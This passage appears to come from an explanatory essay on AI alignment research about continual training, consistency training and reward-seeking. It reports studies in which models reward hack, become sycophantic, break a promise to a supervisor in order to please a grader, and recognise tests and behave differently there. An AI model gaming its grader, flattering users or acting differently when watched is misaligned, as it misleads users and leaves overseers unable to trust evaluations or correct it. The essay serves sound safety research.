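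### Training that continues during deployment

When prompts change after release, a developer can keep collecting new ones and retraining, as Cursor does. Christiano (2021) argues in *Low-stakes alignment* that this deals with distribution shift as long as no small group of decisions matters much. The system may do badly for a while when its inputs change, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large.

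Christiano's goal is for the system's total loss, compared with a model that always acts as intended, to grow no faster than

ρ · k · √T

Here T is the number of decisions, and k is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given one. ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause if every later decision is good. It has the same role as u in DAgger's guarantee, where u measures how well an expert could recover from one wrong action.

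Suppose a bad reply can cost the retailer at most £20, and the assistant writes 100 replies before an update takes effect. Ignoring constants, the bound is £2 a reply after a million replies and 20p a reply after 100 million. Now suppose one reply could do £10 million of irreversible damage. After 100 million replies, the bound would be £100,000 a reply, which is too high to be useful. Retraining can reduce the average cost of errors, but the assistant learns from a catastrophic reply only after the damage is done.

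The square-root bound is proven for convex problems, where following the slope downhill leads to the best solution. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, but Christiano gives informal reasons to expect a similar result. The argument also assumes that the reward correctly measures the value of each decision. Frequent feedback from real users doesn't ensure this, as the GPT-4o update showed. Christiano warns that even with low stakes, a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. In *Low-stakes Control*, a 2025 talk about AI systems that might sabotage research, Hebbar says that training works better when the harm takes many actions, because there are more examples to learn from, but that a poor reward can make a well-behaved model worse.

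Barzdukas and colleagues tested continual training with questions labelled by year, from 2024 to 2027. Each of their three policies had a different cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026), answering questions up to that year and refusing later ones. SFT gave the policy with the 2024 cutoff most of the weight. The researchers then trained the model on questions from 2025, then on questions from 2026.

| Stage | Most common policy | Share of answers | Accuracy on 2027 |
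|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | Answers up to 2024 | 78% | 0% |
| After training on 2025 | Answers up to 2025 | 81% | 0% |
| After training on 2026 | Answers up to 2026 | 96% | 0% |

In the first update, the 2025 and 2026 policies could both answer every training question, and training favored the 2025 policy, which had appeared three times as often in the SFT data. This result fits the theorem about tied policies and explains why training on one year helped so little with the next.

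In Christiano's bound, the average loss shrinks the longer the system runs. The year-by-year model shows how the loss might recur instead. If the retailer retrained such an assistant after the first 1,000 questions of each year, it could get 1,000 bad replies every year, because the mixture contains no policy that works for every year. Faster updates would reduce the number of bad replies, and a retailer could probably tolerate the remaining ones if they were only refusals. But faster updates would not help if the first bad reply of the year were irreversible. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest removing dates and similar clues from prompts where possible, so that a model has fewer ways to tell new tasks from old ones.

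### Training on labels the model produces itself

Continual training also needs a constant supply of labels. One option is consistency training, which needs no human labels because it trains a model on its own outputs to make it more consistent. For example, the model can write several answers and learn from the one it assigns the highest probability, or revise a draft and learn from the revision.

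Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 model organisms they made from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults: it exploited flaws in how its work was scored (reward hacking), gave harmful advice on many subjects after learning to give it on one (emergent misalignment), relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, or confirmed users' wrong answers to maths problems (sycophancy). The table shows how often the fault became less common, and the average change in percentage points for two kinds of training.

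| Built-in fault | Runs in which it fell | Plain self-training | Matching internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −7.1 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −0.8 | −17.2 |
| Misleading patterns | 50% | – | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | −0.7 | +18.8 |

In plain self-training, the model writes one answer to each prompt and learns to imitate it, with no selection. Africa and Mani ran this as a control for the consistency methods. The last column shows a consistency method that trains the model to process a prompt in the same way with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's suggested answer. When the model is already sycophantic without the cue, this training can reinforce the sycophancy.

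Africa and Mani think the outcome depends on how stable the fault is. Their sycophantic models nearly always used the same pattern of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms. When the models wrote training answers, the KL divergence between the distributions from the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. If they are right, training a model to agree with itself would preserve sycophancy but remove reward hacking.

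Selection can make a fault more or less common among the answers a model learns from. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic and it learns from the highest-scoring of three. If sycophantic answers always score higher than honest ones, 78% of the chosen answers are sycophantic. If they always score lower, only 6% are, and if the scores are unrelated to sycophancy, the figure stays at 40%. In most of the experiments, scores had little relation to the fault, and training without selection reduced reward hacking about as much as training with it. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause was the overall change in the kind of answers the model learned from. Yet they attribute the increase in sycophancy to selection, because plain self-training didn't produce it. This explanation is incomplete, since selection should have little effect when scores are unrelated to the fault.

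In a control closer to RLHF, an outside reward model chose the best of the model's own answers. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment again became less common, but sycophancy became more common even with a separate judge. Earlier preference training did seem to limit this increase. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, but on average left it almost unchanged in the Instruct versions.

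Training could also weaken a behaviour it didn't target, the refusal of harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, where higher scores mean more compliance with such requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani didn't test models that deliberately hide their faults, and they leave open whether artificially induced faults respond to training like natural ones.

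### Following the grader instead of the developer

Two policies can give the same good answers for different reasons. One does what the developers intend, and the other does whatever it predicts will earn reward from the grader, the system that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both get the same score in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second behaviour reward-seeking and present a way to measure it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and related risks.

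Researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and the company's leaders prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same tasks. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that each copy's behaviour shifts towards what its documents say the grader rewards. Documents about the grader alone would give an ambiguous result, because a model might infer that its users want the same thing. In a check on short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whose preferences several models had learned to follow.

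Højmark and colleagues applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
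| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also followed the grader more on style, such as which quotation marks to use. Results for conflicts between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed little over the run, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents. Deliberately training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack similarly raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

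Nobody built reward-seeking into o3, so this is better evidence about ordinary training than the labelled-question experiments. But it comes from unreleased versions, mostly on coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to vary with context. The effect may also depend on the training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect.

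### Why more varied prompts may not be enough

In the Sokoban experiment, varied prompts worked because a model that ignored its instructions began to lose reward. A reward-seeking model doesn't lose reward in this way. If developers add a new kind of prompt and reward the intended answer, the model can get full reward by predicting which answer the grader will score highly. If it predicts wrongly, training improves its predictions. And if the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend, training favours the reward-seeking model over one that follows their intentions.

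More varied training could even make reward-seeking more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that spread a trait during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

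Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 answers. If they all come from one type of task, all of them can reinforce a habit suited to that task. If they are split evenly among 100 types, each task-specific habit gets only 1,000 relevant answers, while reward-seeking, meaning working out what the grader rewards, can still benefit from all 100,000. A toy model in *Physics of RL* also suggests that reward-seeking can start out very rare and still outcompete task-specific habits if the training is varied enough. The boundary between these outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

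Trying to do what the developers intend is also a general strategy, so variety could favour that instead. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues' results with varied scenarios about honesty and other traits are consistent with this. Which strategy the model learns may depend on how common each is at the start and how often the grader rewards the wrong thing. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training determines a model's motives less than it determines the model's actions. The paper treats this as an opportunity as well as a risk, because developers might be able to preserve good motives even when some environments reward bad behaviour.

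### Models that recognise tests

Explicit labels such as "Distribution: A" are artificial, but models can also detect subtler signs that a prompt comes from a test. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. Developers who try to measure prompt shift with invented scenarios may therefore learn only how the model behaves in tests.

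When a prompt openly set a grader's preferences against a user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. A developer who saw only that answer might conclude that the model put users first. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues taught their models about the grader through documents instead of describing it in the prompt.

Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it is aware of a grader. The two versions of o3 discussed graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. But Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which alignment training carried over to new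 situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.
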